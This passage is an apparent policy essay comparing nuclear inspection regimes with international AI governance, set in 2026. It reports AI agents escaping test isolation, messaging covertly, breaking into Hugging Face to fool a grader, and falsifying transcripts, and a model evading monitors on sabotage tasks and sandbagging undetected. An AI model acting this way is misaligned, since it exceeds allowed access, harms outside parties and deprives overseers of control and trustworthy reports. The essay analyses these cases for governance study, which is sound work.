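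States could avoid this decision by requiring strong protection for every model above a compute threshold. Suppose, for illustration, that this protection costs $50 million per model and that one in five models is dangerous. A test costs $2 million, misses one dangerous model in ten and never gives a false alarm. Developers who protected only the models that the test identified would spend an average of about $11 million per model, or $39 million less. However, 2% of all models would be dangerous and poorly protected. Protecting every model is the better choice if leaving a dangerous one poorly protected causes more than $39 million ÷ 0.02 = $1.95 billion in expected harm. If poor protection raised the chance of theft by five percentage points, a theft would have to do at least $39 billion of damage to reach that level. Governments that fear catastrophic misuse could reasonably pay for blanket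 protection and keep inspectors out of model testing. The threshold would still miss small models that developers had trained with the help of large ones.

Suppose states ban the release of any model above a danger threshold unless it has adequate safeguards. Inspectors have to judge what the model can do, how well the safeguards work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Those judgments are a safety assessment, even if the feared harm is a cyberattack and officials call the rule a security measure.

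Judging whether a model is safe is also difficult. Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer biology questions very well and still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Nuclear regulators have more specific criteria. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, has a goal of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation.

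| Rule | Separate rules | Separate evidence | Separate institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Yes, once states have chosen the number | Yes | Easy |
| Standard for protecting weights | Only if a number such as FLOP decides which weights it covers | In part | Possible |
| Ban on release without safeguards | No | No | No, because the enforcer has to assess safety |

### Why the evidence overlaps

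A single test result can affect how a developer stores a model, who may use it and whether training continues. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the company must apply strong security controls if it finds that a model has "High" cyber capability, meaning that the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks. OpenAI must also have safeguards against misuse before outside customers get the model, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

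Some findings trigger only security controls. For example, a model reaches the High level for AI self-improvement if it is as useful to OpenAI's researchers as a good mid-career engineer. A separate security body could enforce the controls required at that level, but somebody would still have to judge how useful the model was.

Other companies also rely on such tests. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that every company policy METR studied in 2024 used capability thresholds. Twelve companies had published policies by December 2025.

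Security and safety overlap most in protecting model weights, because a developer has to protect them from thieves and may also have to stop the model from copying them out itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a test of whether an AI system can secretly copy a model's weights out of a computer system while completing a legitimate task. To judge whether a developer's defences are good enough, an auditor may therefore need to know how good the model is at defeating them. Nuclear guards do not have this problem, because plutonium cannot act to get past them.

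Safety assessors in turn depend on security. Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests, so even excellent safeguards on the released version would not prevent misuse of the stolen copy.

### The finding on GPT-6 Astra

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI applied its framework to the then unreleased GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It strengthened encryption and other protections for model weights, restricted access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

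According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause was not due to the Astra tests alone. It was also a response to an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

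On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical finding in *Path to Astra* (2026). It also restricted public use of the model. Only a small group of testers would initially be able to use it for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI would later extend this access to more people working on defence. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

An outside inspector would have struggled to check the finding itself. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. This is strong evidence, but to judge whether OpenAI had chosen the right level of protection,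 an inspector would have had to repeat some of the work or trust the company.

Once OpenAI had settled on a level, many of the internal measures would have been much easier to verify. Inspectors could have checked whether the company encrypted saved copies of the weights, cut its test environments off from the internet and stopped training for two weeks.

The safeguards for public use raise harder questions. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of *jailbreaks* (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions), compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Inspectors could confirm both numbers without learning whether 91.5% was enough. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a user who made 20 attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI has other systems to detect and block misuse, so the real chance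 should be lower, but safety assessors would have to estimate it.

OpenAI's monitoring of Astra is both a security control and a safety measure. Automated systems read the model's reasoning and actions and stop actions that look unauthorised, whether Astra is working inside OpenAI or for a customer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes succeeded on sabotage tasks when instructed to evade the company's internal monitors. An auditor who confirmed only that the monitors were switched on would have missed this weakness. The overview also reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without the monitors detecting it. This is perhaps worse for a separate security body, because it could make a dangerous model seem to need little protection. OpenAI found these problems mainly in tests designed to provoke them, and reported that Astra was generally less likely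 than Sol to violate restrictions.

OpenAI is also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An international inspectorate that relied on companies' own danger levels would have to keep up with such changes or negotiate its own levels.

### Why Britain renamed its institute

The British government gives both tasks to one organisation, the AI Security Institute, which it set up in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025. Its researchers study how AI could help hackers and other criminals, and whether AI systems could escape human control. Its cyber specialists and the team that studies autonomous systems plan to test together whether a model could attack a developer's computers and take the weights. Two separate bodies would need many of the same experts for this testing.

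The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release on the new name, said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said its work "won't change".

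The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, was disappointed. One of its directors said the government appeared to be turning from safety to national security, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The concern was reasonable for subjects such as bias, but the AI Security Institute kept its work on loss of control. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. "Security" in the institute's name refers to national security, but much of its work is safety assessment in the sense used here.

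Britain's experience shows that one team can do both jobs well enough for companies and governments to use its findings. It is weaker evidence about an international inspectorate, because the institute is a research organisation that works with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily. Its results can't stop a release, so companies have less reason to fight unwelcome ones.

### A treaty with both kinds of audit

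Scholefield and colleagues propose combining security verification and safety assessment in a "conditional AI safety treaty". Its compute threshold would determine which developers must accept audits of their models, information security and management, rather than cap the compute they could use. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need the United States and China as members.

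Public AI safety institutes would test each model periodically during development. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and whether its managers took risks seriously, much as IAEA missions study safety culture at nuclear plants by reading documents and interviewing staff. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to ensure that development paused.

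The proposal assigns auditors according to the access they need. It gives model testing to public bodies because testers may have to examine a model's weights and retrain it. It leaves security and management audits to private auditors because these audits are less likely to expose sensitive information, and other high-risk industries already have established methods for them. A treaty that combined safety and security rules would therefore probably still use separate institutions, but the split would be between public and private auditors rather than international and national ones.

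Because the same FLOP threshold would trigger both audits, security auditors could begin without waiting for the results of the safety audit. This is simple, but the auditors could not tell from the threshold alone that Astra needed better protection than a weaker model trained with as much computing. To make that distinction, the treaty would need further levels of protection, and somebody would have to assign models to them.

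The least convincing part of the design is the requirement that the institutes determine that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The UK institute has said that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. A strict institute might therefore never approve a model, in which case the filter would work as a cap, while a more lenient one might approve models on weak evidence.

The proposal is also unclear about who could stop a project. Its summary gives the institutes authority to pause development, but its detailed recommendations leave enforcement to states. This would matter most if a government were training the model itself. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international institution might conduct inspections, mainly of computing and facilities, to reduce suspicion between states. That institution might discover that a government had continued a prohibited run, but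 it would depend on that government's institute to decide that the run should stop.

### The case for keeping inspectors out of safety

Factual findings are harder to dispute than judgements about safety. If an international body had to decide whether Astra was safe to release, OpenAI could cite a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack tempting but forbidden targets in 56% of runs and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute could respond with its own simulations, in which Astra carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did (reported on 28 September and listed in *Updates on AISI's work*).

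Both results may be correct, because the tests and conditions differed. OpenAI added a note to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting. But a government that disliked the body's verdict could cite whichever test suited it. It would find it much harder to dispute a report from inspectors that 5,000 registered chips were missing from a data centre.

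Inspectors who don't assess safety also see fewer secrets. A safety assessment can weaken security, because each tester who holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another target. National institutes might be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, and would then have to accept one another's results. An international inspectorate with staff from rival states would find it even harder to get access.

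Testing can be dangerous. The UK institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber tests, and in October 2026 it described how it was making its test environment more secure. An inspectorate that never ran dangerous models would avoid this risk.

These advantages are greatest for a body that only monitors computing. Auditors who check how a developer protects its model weights would see fewer of its technical secrets than model testers do, but their list of gaps in its defences would be very useful to a spy. The auditors could keep the details at the site and send the international body only a pass or fail for each requirement.

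### Three mandates at one nuclear plant

Nuclear specialists call the overlap between safety, security and safeguards the "3S" interface, an idea the G8 governments promoted at their 2008 summit in Japan. For example, safety staff, guards and IAEA inspectors use much of the same information about a reactor's spent fuel pool. Safety staff need to know what is in the pool to work out how much heat the water must remove, guards need to know what a thief or saboteur could reach, and inspectors compare the operator's list with the fuel they find.

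Safety, security and safeguards measures can interfere with one another. A new crane that makes fuel handling safer might block an inspection camera's view of the spent fuel pool. The plant's security staff may worry about a device that sends data outside the plant. Such conflicts are usually cheaper to settle during design than after construction.

The mandates nevertheless remain separate. If the IAEA's inspectors find the pool leaking but every fuel assembly there, they have no diversion to report, although they would presumably warn the operator. A missing assembly is a serious problem for them whatever the pool's condition. The institutions are less separate than the mandates. The IAEA handles safeguards in one department, and safety and security together in another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also inspects plants for both safety and cybersecurity.

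Security and safety mandates can therefore be separate even when their evidence overlaps. The nuclear version is easier because physical quantities determine how much protection material needs. The international convention on protecting nuclear material puts 2 kg or more of unirradiated plutonium in its highest category, along with highly enriched uranium that contains at least 5 kg of uranium-235. Officials can look up the category in a table without testing what a particular batch of plutonium can do. For model weights, the closest equivalent is the amount of computing used in training, which is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is.

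### Which rules separate cleanly

A compute cap can be verified without assessing safety, and so can supporting rules such as a duty to register chips. The same is true of a standard for protecting model weights if it covers every model above a compute threshold and requires the same controls for all of them. An auditor doesn't need to test a model to check that the developer has applied those controls, but may still need to know what the model can do to judge whether they would contain it.

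States that wanted protection to match the danger could have national assessors assign each model to a security level. International inspectors would then check the controls for that level without seeing the tests. This might work well between allies, but a government that wanted to hide a powerful model could assign it to a low level, and the inspectors would have no independent way to find out. The IAEA avoids relying on a government's word by measuring the nuclear material itself.

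The inspectorate could ask assessors from a third country to retest a few models chosen at random. This would make false classifications riskier, but governments would have to give some outsiders the access that separation was supposed to avoid.

Security verification alone cannot enforce a ban on releasing dangerous models without safeguards. States can let national regulators decide whether a model is safe to release, or they can create an international safety assessor and accept that it will sometimes overrule them.

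## Does the line between accident and diversion hold when an AI failure is global?

The nuclear division of labour depends on two differences between diversion and accidents. Diversion is deliberate and threatens other countries, while an accident is unintended and does most of its damage close to the plant.

This arrangement is poorly suited to accidents that do most of their damage abroad. Such accidents are rare with reactors, but they could be a large part of the danger from AI.

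### Four AI cases

If a government secretly trains a system that an international agreement prohibits, that is diversion in the full sense, because the government means to break the agreement and other countries bear much of the danger. The system might also escape its operators. The government would not have intended that accident, but inspectors who found the project in time would prevent it too.

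If thieves copy a developer's model weights, they act deliberately, but the developer and its government are victims. The nuclear field would treat the theft as a security matter and leave it to the state. Police can sometimes recover stolen plutonium, but Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that weights cannot be recalled once they leave a provider's control. The thieves could use the model anywhere, so the country that failed to protect it may suffer no more than any other.

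A developer might also carelessly release a dangerous model, for example because its tests missed the model's ability to help people make a biological weapon. The developer intends to release the model but not to arm anyone. It can withdraw a model that customers use only on its own servers, but not one whose weights it has published. A regulator that allows the weights to be published has therefore in effect decided for every country.

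Finally, an AI system might escape its operators' control without any human wanting it to. Unlike a reactor, it may search its containment for weak points while pursuing a task. The engineers responsible for the system would call the escape an accident, but the owner of a computer it broke into would probably call it an attack.

| Case | Do those responsible for the system intend the breach or harm? | Who could suffer | Who would deal with it under the nuclear division |
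|---|---|---|---|
| A state secretly trains a prohibited system | Yes | Mainly other countries | International inspectors |
| Thieves take the weights | No, only the thieves do | Any country | The state where the theft happens |
| A developer carelessly releases a dangerous model | No | Any country | The national regulator |
| A system escapes its operators' control | No | Any country | The national regulator |

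The nuclear line between accident and diversion holds in the first case but not in the other three, at least when the model is capable enough to cause global harm. Most models are not that capable, and a careless release of a weak one can safely be left to national regulators.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The fourth case has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never planned to release. The models ran as *agents*, which work through a task on a computer by themselves. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company had turned off some safeguards for the test but meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

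METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never joined. Many of those that did had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their answers.

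The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update on 28 July that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

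OpenAI took a long time to understand what was going on:

| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public that an autonomous AI system attacked it |
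| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity with Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public that its models were responsible |

The victim therefore announced the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably behind it. Foreigners also noticed the Chernobyl accident first, but the Soviet authorities already knew it had happened. A treaty duty to warn other countries would have achieved nothing here until 20 July, because the party with the duty did not know it had anything to report.

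Outsiders can only partly verify this account. METR's team of three spent six days at OpenAI, focused on the week of the attack, and relied heavily on AI tools that it called often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, although METR wrote that, except where noted, this left out nothing important to its conclusions.

An international inspectorate that counted chips would probably have found no violation, because OpenAI was running its own models on its own systems in a test meant to make them safer. The incident began before any release, so a national regulator that examined only finished products would also have missed it.

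A similar failure has since crossed a border. Australia's prime minister confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, Biometric Update reported. An Australian review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data. The harm was apparently slight, but Australia had no say over the American company's test.

### How close this was to a catastrophe

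The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, made the July attack the subject of its first brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. By that definition, OpenAI lost control of some agents for at least several days. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described the events as "significant loss of control", according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*.

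OpenAI could end the incident by shutting down its own systems. It stopped the tests soon after investigating the alert of 19 July, and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with that family of models. On 29 July, it found another version still in use. To cause a catastrophe, an AI system would presumably have to keep running on computers its developer did not control, and do far more damage before anyone could stop it. The July agents also had the very narrow aim of passing a test, and the attack did not improve their scores.

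The missing safeguards make the case harder to interpret. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. If those results are right, ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the trouble. But OpenAI designed the tests behind them after the event, when it knew what to look for.

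Precautions may also become less effective as models improve. In early July OpenAI removed the agents' access and repaired the affected system. It restarted the tests on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another way onto the internet. METR found that agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A more capable system might hide its actions much better.

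The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can cause unintended harm outside the organisation that runs them, and that the organisation may be slow to notice. It is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, because people contained it and nobody knows how the danger grows with capability. The UN panel similarly does not predict a severe loss of control, but it refuses to treat the uncertainty as a sign that these systems will remain controllable.

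### How much risk would one country accept for everyone?

If a state counts only its own losses, it accepts 1/*s* times the risk that would be best for the world, where *s* is its share of the damage. For a global AI failure, one can estimate *s* from the country's share of the world's population or of its economic output. These are rough current figures, with output at market exchange rates:

| Country | Share of population | Accepted risk, relative to the best level | Share of output | Accepted risk, relative to the best level |
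|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 25 times | 26% | 4 times |
| China | 17% | 6 times | 17% | 6 times |
| United Kingdom | 0.8% | 125 times | 3.4% | 29 times |

Population is the natural measure if the harm is mainly deaths, and output if it is mainly economic. The choice matters a great deal for the United States but hardly at all for China.

Despite these multiples, governments would not necessarily be reckless in absolute terms. Even a selfish government would spend heavily to prevent a disaster large enough to threaten everyone, because its own losses would be enormous. Suppose the damage would be $200 trillion and each $10 billion spent on safety halves the probability of disaster. The best level of risk for the world would be about 1 in 13,900. The United States would accept about 1 in 3,600 if its share of the damage matched its share of world output, or 1 in 555 if it matched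 its share of world population. Net of the savings on safety, the extra risk would cost the world about $22 billion in the first case and $300 billion in the second.

The gains from being first make this worse, because they are private. A country that builds a powerful system before its rivals may gain military and commercial advantages, partly at their expense. Suppose that every dollar spent on safety also costs the country *g* dollars of these advantages through delay. The state then minimises (1 + *g*)*x* + *p*(*x*)*sD*, and accepts a risk of

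*p* = (1 + *g*)/(*ksD*)

If the advantages come entirely at other countries' expense, the best level for the world does not change. With *g* = 1, the American multiple doubles to about 8 by output or 50 by population. But some gains from speed are shared, such as earlier medical discoveries, and those would justify somewhat more risk for everybody.

### Do governments want the same thing?

The best reply to this argument is that no government wants to lose control of an AI system. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage observes that people generally don't want AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easier to build. But a government can have a motive to divert plutonium. Iran's government, for example, may believe that a bomb would make it safer, even though a bomb would make Israel feel less safe.

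If this is right, governments need less policing over loss of control than over weapons, but Brundage does not conclude that they need none. He thinks the common interest could let states negotiate minimum safety and security standards, and then audit everyone with very large amounts of computing power. Each country would then know that the others were at least doing the basics and would feel less pressure to abandon caution.

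Brundage is less convincing when he credits the IAEA with helping to prevent another accident on Chernobyl's scale. Fukushima received the same top rating on the international scale, although it released much less radioactivity. National regulators, rather than the IAEA, also oversee reactor safety. But the argument about interests does not depend on his claim about the IAEA.

The US and China show some sign of sharing these interests. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said talks with China would cover good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. In November 2026, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that the two countries should ensure AI stays under human control, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

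Governments can agree on the worst outcome and still make it more likely by racing each other. Suppose two rival countries would each lose 100 units in an AI catastrophe, and each country that hurries raises the probability of catastrophe by two percentage points. Each decision to hurry then adds 2 units to each country's expected loss. If only one country hurries, it also gains an advantage worth 5 units, and its rival loses 5.

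If both countries are careful, neither loses anything. But whatever its rival does, a country does better by hurrying, because the added risk gives it an expected loss of 2 units, while hurrying either gains it 5 or avoids a loss of 5. Both therefore hurry, even though they agree completely about how bad the catastrophe would be. Neither gets ahead, each loses an expected 4 units, and both would prefer that neither had hurried.

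In this example, a country stops hurrying only if it believes the added risk is more than five percentage points, and governments may misjudge that risk. If the true figure were ten points and both countries believed it was two, both would hurry and each would lose an expected 20 units. The shared interest Brundage describes would protect them only if they understood the danger.

Their beliefs do seem to differ. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, Britain's AI Security Institute wrote that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though this was highly uncertain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that Trump has called the technology "almost completely good" while saying that people must be careful with it. He has also made winning the AI race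 against China a national priority, according to the Associated Press report *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, carried by WSOC-TV. A government can race without wanting a disaster if it thinks the danger is small.

OpenAI's experience shows the risk of relying on self-interest alone. The company had strong reasons to keep its agents out of its own research systems and to avoid bad publicity, but its staff saw warning signs from late May and did not recognise what they meant. Regulators could make the same kind of mistake about a much more capable system.

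When an AI system can do harm anywhere, one country's mistake in judging it safe can affect every country. Suppose ten countries each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 65%. Even a country with an excellent regulator would be exposed to that risk, whereas if the harm stayed local, it would suffer mainly from its own mistakes.

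### The comparison with laboratory leaks

Biological accidents, like AI accidents, can spread far beyond the country that causes them. A pathogen released from a laboratory by mistake can copy itself, much as people can copy model weights. A strain of influenza that had disappeared in the 1950s returned in 1977 and spread around the world. Many scientists suspect that it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. In 2004 researchers in Beijing caught SARS in connection with their laboratory's work. The resulting outbreak reached nine people and killed one before health officials contained it.

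Governments have mostly responded as they did to reactor accidents. National authorities regulate laboratories, and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes biosafety guidance that states can ignore. States do have a legal duty to notify the WHO of outbreaks that may become an international emergency. No government wants an epidemic, so their interests align about as well as Brundage expects them to for AI. Even so, governments have not created a general system of international safety inspection.

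Smallpox is an exception. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, are authorised to hold the virus, and WHO teams regularly inspect both laboratories for safety and security. The WHO inspects them because a release could do so much harm, whether or not it suspects either government of wanting to cause an epidemic. These inspections are a better precedent for international AI safety inspection than anything the IAEA does at power reactors, but they cover only two sites, both governments consent to them, and the WHO cannot close either laboratory.

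The 1979 anthrax leak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk shows the problem with sorting cases by intent. More than 60 people died after a military laboratory accidentally released spores. The leak was an accident, but the laboratory was part of a secret weapons programme that deliberately violated the Biological Weapons Convention, and the authorities blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the damage stayed local, but a contagious pathogen released in the same way could have spread abroad. A state that secretly trained a prohibited AI system might likewise have an accident and lie about it to protect the secret.

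The biological comparison has limits. An outbreak usually starts small, and doctors can isolate patients or develop a vaccine, whereas thieves can send copies of a model around the world within hours. But unlike a pathogen, an AI system needs suitable hardware, which people may be able to switch off.

### Three remedies

States could move the rules against catastrophic AI accidents into the core of an international agreement. An international body would then decide how much risk was acceptable, or at least set limits that no national regulator could relax. This deals most directly with the problem of 1/*s*, because the body should count every country's losses. It would also stop the most careless regulator from deciding for everyone. But a single body can be wrong, and its mistake would apply everywhere. It would also need enough access to models to assess their safety, and governments have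 repeatedly refused an equivalent for reactors.

Alternatively, states could agree on minimum safety rules and leave the rest to national regulators. Chinese and Western scientists proposed something like this in Venice in 2024, in a statement that Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Developers would have to show their domestic authorities that their systems would not cross agreed red lines, such as copying themselves without human approval. An international body would ensure that states adopted a few basic measures, including model registration and early-warning thresholds. It could later set standards for checking that states enforced their own rules, and countries could deny market access to those that did not comply. The scientists thought that states would eventually need to go further.

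An agreed minimum can remove most of the loss even if it falls well short of the ideal. In the $200 trillion example, a country that bore 4% of the damage would accept 25 times the best level of risk, at a net cost to the world of $300 billion. A minimum that held the risk to five times the best level would cut that cost by almost nine-tenths, to about $34 billion.

But inspectors can't observe a risk of 1 in 2,800. They would have to check specific precautions, such as whether a developer monitors its agents during tests, and hope that these reduce the risk by about the right amount. After the July attack, OpenAI began requiring such monitoring for all training by trial and error and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

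Brundage sees two weaknesses in such a minimum. States may agree only on rules against the most obvious dangers, and auditors might not notice if a company disabled an important safety feature because it was slowing research. He adds that some dangerous changes could conceivably take hours or even seconds, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to give other countries about a year's warning. Occasional inspections would do little against changes that fast, so the minimum would probably have to include continuous monitoring.

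The remaining option is to assign responsibility by scale of harm, regardless of intent. An international body would oversee any system that could do global damage, whether the danger came from a government, a thief, a careless developer or the system itself. National regulators would handle the rest. This is how the world treats smallpox, and it would cover all four AI cases. It also avoids disputes about what a government intended, which matter little to people in other countries who suffer the damage.

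However, somebody has to decide in advance which systems could do global damage. The WHO can identify a dangerous virus by name, but nobody has a list of dangerous models. OpenAI regarded the July evaluations as routine, so it probably would not have put them in the highest category. Computing power is only a rough guide to danger, and testing each model would itself be a safety assessment.

An agreed minimum looks like the most practical of these remedies, because governments would give up the least and it could still remove much of the excess risk. Scale of harm is the better guide to what the minimum should cover, and it would have to cover theft of model weights, careless releases and loss of control. If states later found a reliable way to identify the most dangerous systems, they could extend the international body's powers over them. But if a single failure could be irreversible, states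 may not get the chance to learn from the first serious one.

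## Whether national AI safety regulation is ready to carry its half

National regulators would make most decisions about AI safety even under an agreed international minimum. As of December 2026, none of the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China has an AI regulator with the powers and expertise of a good nuclear one. The EU comes closest in legal powers, because the European Commission can order a dangerous model off the EU market. The UK probably has the strongest government team for testing models, but that team cannot stop a release.

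### Six conditions for a working regulator

A good nuclear regulator can license or stop a plant, is independent of those who promote nuclear power, and has enough experts. The operator is responsible for safety and must report incidents and pay for accidents. In the United States, for example, the Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of large reactors to carry liability insurance and contribute to a shared fund, which together provide about $16 billion.

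For AI in December 2026, the same conditions give an uneven picture:

| Condition | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to license or stop | No federal power; states can fine | Can withdraw a model, but no licensing | None | Assessment before some public releases |
| Independence from promotion | Weak federally, better in New York | Partial | Partial | Weak |
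| Technical staff | Few for the size of the industry | Growing, but little tested | Strong | Scattered |
| Responsibility on the developer | In three states | Yes | No specific duty | Yes, for public services |
| Incident reporting | In three states | Yes | No specific duty | Partial |
| Liability or insurance | General law | Stricter product liability from 9 December | General law | General law |

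### Who can stop a dangerous model

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

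This is still weaker than a nuclear licence, because a developer can release a model in Europe without asking permission, and the Commission has to discover any problem afterwards. By then a recall may be useless if the developer has published the weights.

China comes closer to requiring prior approval. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The assessments deal largely with prohibited content, and the rules do not cover models developed or used only internally. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, report that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, has recently also required safety testing and protection against loss of control. Officials have visited Chinese developers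 to discuss restricting the release of their most advanced models.

No US federal agency has general power to block the release of an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for government review of powerful models before they reach the public. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review and that the final order cut this to 30 after the industry objected. Lee and Hedlin urge the White House to publish its testing framework and make it binding.

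The United Kingdom has no frontier AI law, and the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 lists no bill for one. Its AI Security Institute therefore still depends on developers' consent.

### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have partly filled the gap in American regulation with laws on catastrophic risks. An earlier version of the Illinois bill defined these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, but they do not need a licence.

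California's law took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives them 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Penalties under the law reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. In the EU, a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined $600 million, 200 times New York's maximum for a repeat violation.

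Illinois went further. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state to require annual independent audits of developers' compliance. The law takes effect in January 2027, but developers do not need a framework or an audit until January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk (Illinois Senate GOP, *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026). The reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. That agency also plans for accidents at Illinois's nuclear plants, so it has experience with a dangerous industry, but it will have to learn a great deal about AI models.

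### The White House Accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the name follows an executive order of the same day directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

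The signatories promise four layers of control:

- The company monitors its models during training and use, for example for cyber and biological dangers, and keeps them from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses it independently.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

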